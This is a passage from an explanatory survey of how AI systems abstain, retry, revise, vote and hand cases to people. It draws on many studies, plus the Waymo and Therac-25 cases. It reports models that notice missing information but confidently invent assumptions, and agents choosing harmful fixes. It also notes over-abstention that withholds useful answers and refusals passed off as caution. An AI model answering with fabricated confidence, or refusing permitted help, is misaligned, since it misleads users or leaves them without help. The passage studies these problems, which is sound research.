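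Instructions and score-based checks can also fail in different ways. Hintsanen (2026) ran a small test, with ten questions of each kind, in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*. When told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o gave no unsupported answers but refused one of the ten answerable questions. A separate gate checked whether repeated answers agreed and whether their words came from the supplied text. It let through answers to all ten answerable questions, but also to seven of the ten questions where two sources conflicted, because the model had consistently answered from one source.

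### Training a model to abstain

Training seems a natural fix for a model that handles "I don't know" badly. One method, TruthRL, scores right answers +1, abstentions 0 and errors −1. It reduces selective risk, but Zhang and colleagues asked whether this is because the model withholds answers it would have got wrong or because it answers better.

One study compared TruthRL with thresholds on the original model, adjusting each threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions. Across three small open models and three sets of factual questions, the original model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on average log-probability and 84.6% for a threshold based on whether several sampled answers agreed in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that it gave more correct answers.

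Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer accurately and afterwards added a threshold on a confidence score. The score came from a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. At equal coverage, this method's average selective risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. All of that advantage came from Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, the method was slightly worse than TruthRL on average.

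The stronger reason to prefer a threshold is that an operator can adjust it. By contrast, retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. However, a probe needs access to the model's internals and labelled answers, which customers of a commercial model often don't have, and sampling several answers takes extra computation.

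### Reasoning models abstain worse

*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length declined fewer of the questions they should have declined than the ordinary versions of the same models did, even in mathematics and science, the fields they had trained on. A larger reasoning budget made one model more accurate on answerable questions but no better, and sometimes worse, at declining the others.

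Later work has repeated the result. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), seven reasoning models all abstained less reliably than people, and they reasoned for at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models photographs with instructions for a robot. Across six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object in the instruction was missing from the picture, but 2.6% when the instruction could have referred to several objects. Raising the reasoning effort made the GPT-5.4 models abstain less.

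*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that, while reasoning, a model will routinely identify missing information, then invent an assumption and give a confident answer. Briefly telling the model that it may abstain changes this behaviour considerably, so the failure lies largely in how it responds after identifying the gap. A system that looks for flags only in the final answer can therefore miss problems the model has already identified.

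Confidence scores may not show when to withhold an answer, because a model's confidence can be justified even when it has answered a question the user didn't ask. In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) had a model reconstruct, from its reasoning alone, the question it seemed to be answering. The system abstained if the reconstruction differed from the real question. With gpt-oss-120b, this method chose correctly between answering and abstaining 76.2% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a method based on token probabilities. Separate programs made two of the three comparisons between the questions, so the method is partly an external monitor.

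### A database assistant that declined to guess

Another way to avoid relying on confidence is to build a system that can answer only certain questions. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes an assistant project that Wu led at Apple between 2021 and 2024. Sales staff asked the assistant for figures such as last week's phone sales in a city. They couldn't read database queries, so they couldn't tell when a number came from the wrong table or counted some shops twice.

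The assistant used a language model to help with the conversation but did not let it handle the figures. If a user typed only "sales", the assistant asked for the product, shop type and city. A fixed program then tried to match the details to one of a few thousand question templates, each written by someone who knew the database. If one matched, the assistant restated the question in plain language and asked the user to confirm it. The program built the query only after the user confirmed, and the database did the arithmetic. If nothing matched, the assistant suggested similar questions that it could answer.

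Wu calls this *structural abstention*. It needs no confidence score, and the refusal comes from the matching program, so it is not a self-flag. In one of his examples, a user asked for sales at premium and standard shops in a city. Some shops belonged to both groups, so adding the two totals would have counted their sales twice. A model writing its own query would probably have returned a plausible number. The assistant instead asked the user to choose one group at a time.

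This design ran for roughly two years. The team also trained a model to write queries directly, using tens of thousands of question-and-query pairs that the assistant had produced. This model handled a wider range of questions, but the team had no way to tell its wrong queries from its right ones, and they never deployed it. They eventually replaced the templates with an agent that looked up names and dates with tools, wrote a query and ran it on the database.

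The agent covered more questions, worked with more date formats and languages, and didn't need a handwritten template for each kind of question. The main obstacles were that it was slow and could handle the same question differently from one time to the next. Engineering work made it fast enough, and the team accepted the inconsistency.

Wu argues that the replacement supports the original principle, because the database still did the arithmetic and the tool calls left a partial record of how the agent reached its answer. His argument is only partly convincing. By his own comparison, the agent fails as the rejected model did, by giving a fluent wrong answer, which the templates were meant to prevent. The team seems to have decided that wider coverage was worth some undetected errors. That decision is hard to judge because Wu publishes no accuracy figures and the team never measured how often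 the first design declined. He also acknowledges that nobody has tested whether users notice more errors when a system fails by refusing.

Wu recommends templates only where users can't check the output, the same kinds of question recur, and errors do more harm than refusals. An analyst who reads queries and often asks new questions should have a system that guesses. In Chow's rule, her *L* is low because she catches mistakes, and her *A* is high because templates would refuse most of what she asks.

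### Answers that are partly sound

Chow's rule treats an answer as entirely sound or entirely faulty, but a long answer can contain one bad claim among several good ones. Suppose an answer makes five claims, four with a 1% chance of being wrong and one with a 40% chance. Each wrong claim carries a penalty of 30. Withholding the whole answer carries a penalty of 6, split equally at 1.2 per claim. The average penalty is 13.2 for releasing everything, 6 for withholding everything, and 2.4 for withholding only the doubtful claim.

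The better policy is often what Wen and colleagues call partial abstention, where the system answers only part of the question. This works only if the remaining claims are useful on their own. A recommended dose without the warning about who shouldn't take the drug may be worse than no answer, so the system has to say what it left out. Partial abstention also requires a flag for each claim, and there is less evidence for flags of this kind. Zong and colleagues, for instance, tested only short questions with a single checkable answer.

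### Urgent questions with no other source

Under Chow's rule, a system should be more cautious when the stakes are higher only if the harm from a wrong answer rises faster than the harm from no answer. Zong and colleagues give the example of an injured person who asks how long they have to file a claim for damages. A lawyer from another field should probably decline to answer. A friend who has just filed a claim in the same court might reasonably answer if the deadline is close and the person can't afford a lawyer.

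If *L* is 400 and the person can easily ask someone else, *A* might be 6, and the system should withhold the answer once the chance of error reaches 1.5%. If the person has nowhere else to turn and would probably miss the deadline, *A* might be 300. The limit is then 75%, so the system should release even an answer that is somewhat more likely wrong than right, clearly marked as doubtful. It would be better still to give the earliest deadline that might apply, since filing too early does far less harm than filing too late.

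The system usually doesn't know what else the user can do. A fixed threshold assumes the same *A* for everyone, so it will be too strict for the people who most need an answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) warns that too much abstention can withhold useful information, and recommends that in medicine it should complement expert oversight, not replace it. When a question is urgent, a bare "I don't know" is the most harmful way to withhold an answer. Wen and colleagues argue that abstaining should lead to a further step, such as asking for the missing details or looking up more information.

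### Thresholds that mostly affect one group

A single confidence threshold can also withhold more answers from some users than from others. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) studied systems that match each request to one of a fixed list of options and pass uncertain cases to a person. In one example, the model classifies a request correctly in English, Swahili and Javanese, but only the English version clears the threshold. Among requests classified correctly in both English and another language, the systems accepted the English version more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

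Separate thresholds for each language did not solve this. When each was fitted to a selective risk of 5%, coverage in English was still 17.3 to 18.9 points above the average for the other languages. The gap remained after the researchers standardised accuracy to 75% in every language, so the models' higher error rate outside English does not fully explain it. This suggests that the models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in those languages.

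*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that withholding more predictions sometimes made the remaining ones less accurate for particular groups, even as average accuracy rose. This can happen when a model relies on a pattern that holds for most people but not for the group. The model is then more confident in its wrong predictions about the group than in its correct ones, so a confidence threshold removes the correct ones first. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so more of the predictions about them are withheld.

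Overall figures can easily hide a drop in coverage for one group. If 5% of requests are in Javanese and coverage for them drops from 90% to 50%, total coverage drops by only two percentage points. Operators should measure coverage and selective risk separately for each group, partly because a provider could present a refusal to serve some users as caution.

Once an operator finds a gap, changing the threshold only trades one harm for another, because a looser threshold gives the group more answers and more errors. Guaranteeing an error rate for every group also reduces coverage. When Salem and colleagues did this for each level of difficulty, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 85% to 48%. A group with few other sources of help has a higher *A*, which favors a looser threshold, but improving the answers avoids the trade-off. Models trained to be about equally accurate across groups became more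 accurate for every group when they withheld uncertain predictions, and translating users' requests narrowed the gap between languages.

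## Generating the answer again

When a system withholds a flagged answer, the user gets nothing, even if the model could have answered correctly on another attempt. More than half of the assistant's 875 flagged answers were already correct. Retrying is therefore a natural first step in a wider policy, but its results depend on why the first answer was faulty and how the system retries.

### Four kinds of retry

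The simplest retry is a *fresh draw*, in which the system sends the same model the same request again, without mentioning the first answer. The result can differ because a model normally picks its words partly at random. If the developer has turned that randomness off, a fresh draw will usually repeat the first answer.

In a *revision*, the model sees its earlier answer, often with the flag or a criticism, and writes a new version. The system can also send the request to a *stronger model*. Brodsky's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?* describes an IBM design that combines the two. A fast model revises its answer once or twice, and a slower, more accurate solver takes over if the answer is still poor. In a *vote*, the model answers several times and the system releases the most common answer.

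### If errors are accidents

The argument for generating another answer is that the first may have been faulty by chance. Suppose every draw has a 5% chance of being faulty, whatever the question, and the model still flags 80% of faulty draws and 5% of sound ones. If the system keeps drawing until it gets an unflagged answer, 1.1% of the released answers are faulty, the same selective risk as when it withheld the flagged ones.

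Unlike withholding, redrawing keeps coverage at 100%. It also takes little extra compute. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the average number of draws as one divided by the chance that a draw is accepted, or about 1.1 draws here.

### If the model always gets the question wrong

Now suppose that the 500 faulty answers come from 500 questions that the model gets wrong on every draw, and that it always gets the other 9,500 right. The flag is as good as before, and its results are independent from draw to draw. On the first draw, it misses 100 faulty answers, which the system releases. The other 400 questions get a second draw, which is also wrong, and the flag misses 20% of those answers, or another 80. After up to five draws, the system has released 500 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 336, faulty answers.

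| Draws allowed | Faults released | Sound answers released | Selective risk | Share of newly released answers that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9,025 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 180 | 9,476 | 1.9% | 15% |
| 3 | 244 | 9,499 | 2.5% | 74% |
| 5 | 336 | 9,500 | 3.4% | 99% |
| No limit | 500 | 9,500 | 5.0% | 100% |

With no limit on the number of draws, the system releases every fault, exactly as it would without a flag.

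*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that, if the check stays the same, the error rate among accepted answers to any one question doesn't depend on how many retries the system allows. But the mix of questions changes with more retries. The system accepts answers to the easy ones after an attempt or two, so later attempts go almost entirely to questions the model can't answer.

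This result depends on the flag being partly random. If the model flagged the same 400 questions every time, retrying them would waste tokens but release no extra faults. Real systems probably fall between these cases.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave models programming tasks and drew programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much more thorough set. The share of programs that passed the basic tests but were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the tasks still unsolved after several attempts tended to be hard. The rise was steep for some models, such as Llama-3.1-70B, and gradual for others.

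Newer results are mixed. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), two small models could retry a program until it passed public tests. For one model, Ornith, 17 of the 54 first answers that passed (31%) failed the final tests, compared with 8 of the 15 retries that passed (53%). For the other, Gemma, 9 of 49 first answers (18%) and 2 of 13 retries (15%) failed, so its retries were no worse. These numbers are small, but even without a selection effect, many programs that passed the public tests were still faulty.

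Retrying can also invalidate a guaranteed error rate. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) considers a check that has at most, say, a 5% chance of accepting any one bad action. If an agent proposes ten bad actions in turn and the check's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one can reach about 40%, even if the agent isn't trying to beat the check. An operator who uses a conformal threshold should therefore calibrate it on the answers the system releases after retries, not on first answers.

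### Capping retries and remembering flags

A small cap on retries keeps most of the benefit. If users lose 6 minutes when they get no answer and 30 when they get a wrong one, as assumed earlier, a single draw loses the assistant's users 8,250 minutes a day. Allowing a second draw reduces the loss to about 7,460 minutes, because users get 451 more sound answers and only 80 more faulty ones. A third draw raises the loss to about 8,860 minutes, and five draws raise it to about 11,070. If a wrong answer wastes 400 minutes, even the second draw does more harm than good.

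Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted each wrong program as a loss four times the gain from a right one. For all four models they examined, the best number of attempts was five or fewer, even if computation were free. With a large enough loss, the best number was zero.

The system should also keep the first flag on record. In the example, an unflagged second answer has a 15% chance of being faulty, compared with 1.1% for an unflagged first answer. A system that looks only at the latest answer would treat them the same. If the second answer is flagged too, its chance of being faulty is 93%, compared with 46% after a single flag, so the system has good reason to stop regenerating.

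A different kind of check can help because models are bad at spotting their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answered questions about medical images and then checked their answers. The odds of a mistaken check were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong, mostly because the models accepted wrong answers.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Larger models made fewer errors overall but about as many of these repeated ones, and signals based on agreement between samples detected them no better than chance. Other models often don't share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. This is a reason to use a different model for the retry, the check or both.

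A stronger model also produces fewer faults for the check to catch. Stroebl and colleagues showed that some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they were given, because too many of their wrong programs passed the tests.

### Asking the model to revise

A revision can repair a wrong answer, but it can also damage a right one that carried a false flag. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, worked out when replacing flagged answers pays off. Let *R* be the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry repairs and *D* the share of flagged right answers that it damages. Retrying raises accuracy only if the flag's precision is above

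*D*/(*R* + *D*).

When the assistant flags an answer as faulty, it is right 46% of the time. At that precision, retrying flagged answers improves overall accuracy only if it fixes wrong answers at more than 1.2 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If faults become rarer and precision drops to 14%, the first rate must be more than six times the second.

Hegde tested this with a separate detector that flagged 540 of 1,319 school mathematics answers, of which about 473 were wrong. The retries, which used examples chosen to fit the suspected error, fixed 58 wrong answers but replaced 50 right ones with wrong ones. Even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have added only about 66 right answers, or five percentage points. The formula still applies to newer models, but the repair rate is a poor guide to theirs because the model tested, LLaMA-2-7B, is very weak by current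 standards.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models revise every answer without new evidence. Accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Two results show how much the effect of revision depends on initial accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and Llama-3.1-70B on yes-or-no reading questions each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model made 19% of its right answers wrong, but it had so few right answers that its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. The larger model made only 5% of its right answers wrong, but it had started with 89% right, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

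The wording of the request also matters. On the reading questions, Zhang found that more forceful instructions to change the answer added more new errors than corrections. Telling the model that its answer was flagged may have the same effect when the flag is false.

Revision works better when the model can check its answer against explicit conditions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on SAT problems, which require finding a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to verify, and revision removed about two thirds of the errors. The gains were smaller and less reliable on BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The middle columns of the table below show shares of all questions.

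| Model | Test | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 17.9% | 0% | 75.6%, 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 12.8% | 13.3% | 35.0%, 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SAT | 3.0% | 0% | 97.0%, 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BBEH, multiple choice | 4.0% | 2.9% | 84.0%, 85.1% |

### Feedback from outside

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, separated detecting an error from repairing it. Their method has a model write its reasoning in distinct steps, find the first faulty one and regenerate from that point. When an outside check against the correct answers flagged the model's wrong answers for it, accuracy improved by 15–31%. The models could evidently repair many errors once the wrong answers had been flagged.

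When the models had to judge their own answers, the method repaired 10.8% of the wrong ones and broke 3.9% of the right ones. At these rates, accuracy improves only if fewer than about 73% of the first answers are right. The method would repair 54 of the assistant's answers a day and break about 370. A model that is right 95% of the time would presumably break a smaller share of its right answers, but that share would have to fall below 0.6% for accuracy to improve.

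A better description of the fault doesn't always help. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a small study of older models, a model was less likely to correct its error when it was told where it had guessed the error was. GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models left many problems unsolved even after several turns of feedback from a teacher.

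A failing test is therefore a better reason to request a revision than a vague doubt, because it is less likely to be a false alarm and the system can rerun it on the new answer. But as the programming results show, a test catches only the faults it checks for.

### Voting among several draws

Voting over repeated answers makes the model's most frequent answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right in 70% of independent draws, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If the model is right in only 30% of draws, the majority is right just 16% of the time. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found many mathematics problems where the right answer turned up too rarely to win a vote. Using several models helps only if their errors differ. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) points out that similar models make the same errors, so their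 agreement doesn't show that an answer is correct.

*IRIS* (Manna, Agrawal et al., 2026) describes a case from materials science in which voting failed even with current models. The agent computes how a crystal's energy changes as its structure shifts. If an automatic check in the workflow fails, the agent applies a stored rule. If no rule fits, a language model picks a fix from a list. If that fails too, a person decides what to do.

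The researchers tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 53 recorded failures, presenting each failure to each model ten times. In 11 of these cases, no fix on the list would work, so the right decision was to stop. The models chose a harmful fix in 25.6% of their decisions on those 11 cases. The researchers then tried applying a fix only when enough of the ten repeats agreed, and stopping otherwise. This left more cases for a person to resolve but removed hardly any of the harmful choices, because the models kept making the same wrong choice.

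In one case, the lowest energy lay near the edge of the grid of structures, so the grid needed to be wider. In 89 of 90 decisions, the models made it denser instead, because the prompt stated that this type of failure meant the grid was too sparse. Switching to another model often helps with the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues studied, but it could not help here because every model received the same misleading sentence.

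Adding three clarifying sentences to the prompts reduced harmful choices on the 11 cases from 25.6% to 0.6%. Manna and colleagues wrote those sentences after seeing the results and tested them on the same cases, so the experiment shows that the original wording caused the errors, but not that the new wording would work on other failures. They also had the software remove any fix that didn't suit the type of failure, which cut harmful choices to 0.17% across all 53 cases. This remedy is more dependable because it works whether or not the model follows the prompt.

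The harmful choices did not lead to wrong scientific results. The workflow reran its checks after every fix, and in replays of stored calculations those checks stopped every wrong result. The system allows only three attempts at each step before involving a person.

### Tokens and delay

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word. If each answer is 500 tokens long, the assistant's 10,000 first answers total 5 million tokens. The table shows what different retries would add, counting only the text the model writes.

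| Retry | Extra draws a day | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| One fresh draw for each flagged answer | 875 | 9% |
| Up to five draws, if the same 500 questions always fail | 1,681 | 17% |
| A vote of five on flagged answers only | 3,500 | 35% |
| One draw from a model that costs ten times as much | 875 | 88% |
| A vote of five on every answer | 40,000 | 400% |

In the second row, 70% of the extra draws go to questions the model never gets right. A revision takes slightly more compute than a fresh draw because the model also has to read its earlier answer, and a separate written critique adds another call. If a second pass produces the flag, every new draw needs its own second pass too.

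Making draws one after another also adds delay. If each answer takes eight seconds, the fifth arrives after 40. Draws for a vote can run in parallel, so they take only as long as the slowest one. But a system that might discard an answer can't show it while the model is still writing, so even users whose answers are never flagged must wait for the whole text.

*Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes a compromise in a deployed translation service, which holds back the first 64 characters and checks them for problems such as untranslated text. It then displays the translation as it arrives and replaces it if a later check fails. Ordinary software runs these checks, so they are not self-flags, but the limits on retrying would suit either. The service tries each model at most once, allows 240 seconds for all attempts combined, and stops trying to recover the stream after six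 failures in a row without progress. If it falls back on a conventional translation program, it labels the result so the reader knows its source.

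## Handing the case to a person

When retries fail, many systems pass the case to a person, as the crystal workflow does after three attempts. Unlike withholding the output, escalation may still get the user a correct answer. But a person can be relied on to catch the error only if they are more accurate than the model on the flagged cases, get the evidence needed to judge them, and judge as well as they would alone. Each of these conditions can fail on a single case, even when the person has plenty of time.

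### Whether the person knows better

Of the assistant's flagged answers, 54% are correct, so a person who answers those questions from scratch only has to be right more than 54% of the time to reduce errors. But people's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether they will manage this, because flagged questions tend to be hard.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested people on such cases using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. People had to say whether each photograph contained an animal. Most photographs don't, because heat or wind often sets off the camera, and the animals that do appear may be distant or camouflaged. An image classifier gave each photograph a score, and the system deferred to a person when the score fell in a range where the classifier was less reliable than people. The system deferred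 about 1% of photographs. The classifier was right on 57.7% of those and 97.8% of the rest.

Individual volunteers who had labelled the collection were right about 96% of the time, judged against the consensus of several people. Accuracy was much lower when Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online and gave each of them 80 deferred photographs. People who didn't see the classifier's answer were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, about the same as chance.

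The researchers chose these 80 photographs so that the classifier had got half of them wrong. If people were equally accurate on the full set of deferred photographs, they would be right about 60% of the time, two percentage points better than the classifier. The participants were beginners with a short training session, and specialists might do better. But an operator can't assume that a person will catch the model's error, since whatever made the case hard for the model may also make it hard for the person.

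The premise is much safer when the person knows something the model doesn't. If an agent can't tell which of two meetings a user wants to move, the user can answer without being cleverer than the agent.

### Telling people that the model deferred

The photograph experiment mainly tested whether people judge as well in such a system as they do alone. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. Bondi and colleagues report the first two figures below, and the other two follow from averages in their results.

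| Message shown with the photograph | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the classifier | 58.4% |
| The classifier deferred | 61.9% |
| The classifier's answer | about 56% |
| The classifier deferred, and its answer | about 59% |

Telling people only that the classifier had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder because they took the message to mean that the photograph was difficult.

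Showing people the classifier's answer did more harm than good. When they saw the answer without being told of the deferral, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on photographs the classifier got right and fell by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. The gain was smaller because people already tended to agree with the classifier's correct answers, so seeing a wrong answer could change more minds.

Whether to show reviewers the answer should therefore depend on the flag's precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong. At these rates, showing the answer helps only if precision is below about 37%. The assistant's precision is 46%, so its reviewers would do better without the answer, but they would do better with it if precision dropped to 14%. The 37% threshold is specific to this experiment, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other tasks or for experts.

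*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found a less welcome effect among clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and gave each of them nine cases, drawn from 45 real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of them can cause the condition, so each case required three diagnoses and three treatment decisions.

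The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of a model's predictions and 134 to see a version that hid the unreliable ones. The screen showed "the model defers to you" in place of each hidden prediction.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the flag was close to ideal. It hid 28 of the 135 predictions, and only about one in ten of the hidden ones was right. The table covers only the conditions with unreliable predictions. "Missed" means the share of patients with a condition whom the clinician didn't treat for it or diagnose with it. "Unneeded" and "false" refer to patients without the condition.

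| | No AI | Unreliable predictions shown | Unreliable predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

The clinicians were far more accurate than the model on these conditions, so the first premise held. Hiding the bad predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about their original level and recovered some of the lost accuracy. But clinicians still missed as many treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions, 11 points more than without AI, a statistically significant increase. Missed diagnoses rose by seven points, which was not significant. False diagnoses fell by the same amount, so the clinicians seem to have become more reluctant to diagnose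 rather than worse at it.

In respiratory failure, undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment, so accepting more undertreatment to reduce overtreatment could be a mistake even where accuracy recovers. The size of the effect is uncertain because the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may explain some of the change. Comparing the two randomised groups avoids this problem, but it shows only that hiding the predictions didn't reduce missed treatments, not that the message increased them.

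Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as a "no", or that the causes the model did name came to mind more easily. The study already included the obvious remedies. Clinicians in this group had to confirm before continuing that a deferral didn't mean the patient was free of the condition, and the form asked them to rate the likelihood of all three conditions every time. Experience with decision-support tools may help more. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used one in practice and by two among those who had, although the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

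The two experiments are compatible. Each photograph raised a single question, and people saw a message saying it was hard. The clinicians saw a gap beside the model's other answers, which is easy to read as a negative finding. Partial abstention carries the same risk, so the system should state that it has not assessed the missing point, and the operator should check how readers interpret the wording.

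People's accuracy can also depend on the mix of cases they get. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) reports a user study in which participants were less accurate on whichever class made up most of the cases passed to them. An exploratory analysis suggests that after a long run of identical answers, people became suspicious and switched when they shouldn't have. If nearly all the cases a reviewer sees should be rejected, the reviewer may start to approve some bad ones because another rejection seems unlikely. The paper recommends telling people that the cases may be unevenly distributed.

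### When an agent stops to ask

A coding agent can hand a case to the user in the middle of a task. Across 500,000 interactive sessions in Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex goals, according to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. Anthropic says in a separate post on agents that it trains for this behaviour by placing Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause rather than assume.

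When Claude Code stops to offer a choice, clarify a request or obtain access, the user usually has something the agent lacks, such as a preference or a password, so escalating makes sense even if the agent is the better programmer. Another 21% of its stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 11% were to get approval before acting.

These figures don't show that the agent stops when it should. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask needless or badly timed questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Claude also classified the reasons. In 32% of interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the agent presumably should have asked in at least some of those cases.

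*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, tests whether agents ask for help when they need it. Its tasks contain missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that an agent discovers only as it works. The score combines the precision of the agent's questions with the share of these problems it asks about, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. Frontier coding agents that could solve the tasks when given complete information did badly when they had to work out what to ask. Some held a wrong belief and never noticed the gap in their information. Others recognised that they were uncertain but made the error anyway, or asked questions too broad to be useful. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward based on the score improved both its questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task.

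The timing of questions matters too. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), agents had to build software from a client's incomplete requirements. In some runs, they asked all their questions before writing any code, and in others they could keep asking as they worked. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 49 of 100 tasks when it asked first and on 26 when it could keep asking. It completed 30 tasks only when it asked first and seven only when it could keep asking. A second model had similar results.

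More chances to ask led to worse software, likely because code written before a late answer still reflects the old assumption. *SWE-Clar* recommends that agents explicitly update their requirements, plans and tests whenever an answer changes an assumption. Asking everything at the start isn't enough, because the gaps in *HiL-Bench* appear only during the work. An agent should probably read all the material and ask what it can before it starts, then stop to ask again if it finds a new gap, and revise its plan before continuing.

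Claude Code's Plan Mode suits this approach. The agent presents its whole plan before acting, and the user can edit and approve it and still step in later. Anthropic introduced it because requests to approve each action cause friction and users sometimes tune them out. A plan is also easier to judge, since a mistaken strategy may be hard to recognise from one command at a time.

A person can still answer a specific, well-timed question wrongly. On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

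The car was right to stop, and the person's answer undid that. The case shows that an escalation can damage a sound decision, just as a revision can damage a sound answer. It doesn't show that people usually make things worse, and Waymo's cars have also made this error repeatedly. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) recounts that the company had recalled its vehicles the month before, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Where a wrong "go ahead" could injure someone, the system should treat the reply as one more piece of evidence and ask again if the reply conflicts with its sensor data.

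### What a hand-over should contain

The person can use only what the system provides, and a bare fault code is close to useless. A well-known example comes from the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a treatment at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, when the machine shut down with the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to the machine explained this as a "dose input 2" error, and the centre had no other documentation of it. The screen classed the event as a "treatment pause", which meant a minor problem, and showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause.

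In fact, the patient had received an overdose, which later simulations put at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, when the prescription was for 180. He was trying to get off the table when the operator pressed the key, and he felt another shock. She couldn't see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same message appeared during the treatment of another patient, who also died of an overdose.

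The codes ran from 1 to 64. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, quotes a memorandum from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found that the operator's manual didn't mention them and the maintenance manual listed them without explaining them. Nothing in the materials indicated that a malfunction could endanger a patient.

An explanation alone might not have saved the patient at Tyler. A technician for the manufacturer later testified that "dose input 2" meant the dose had been either too high or too low. An operator who knew this would still have seen a reading of 6 units out of 202 and might well have concluded that the dose was too low. The reading was false, probably because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors, a condition the program didn't report. A hand-over therefore has to make clear how far the person can trust the evidence in it. It also has to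 offer a check that doesn't depend on the part that may have failed, as a working camera would have done at Tyler.

The one-key restart was also a poor default. If a signal can mean either a harmless delay or a lethal dose, the system should assume a lethal dose until someone rules it out. Similarly, an agent should keep the action on hold if the person doesn't reply or can't tell whether the problem is serious.

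Leveson and Turner caution that the interface was "really a side issue" in the Therac-25 accidents. The earlier Therac-20 had the same software error, but its independent protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error only blew fuses. A better error message gives a person a chance to prevent harm, but a hardware block can work even if nobody understands the message.

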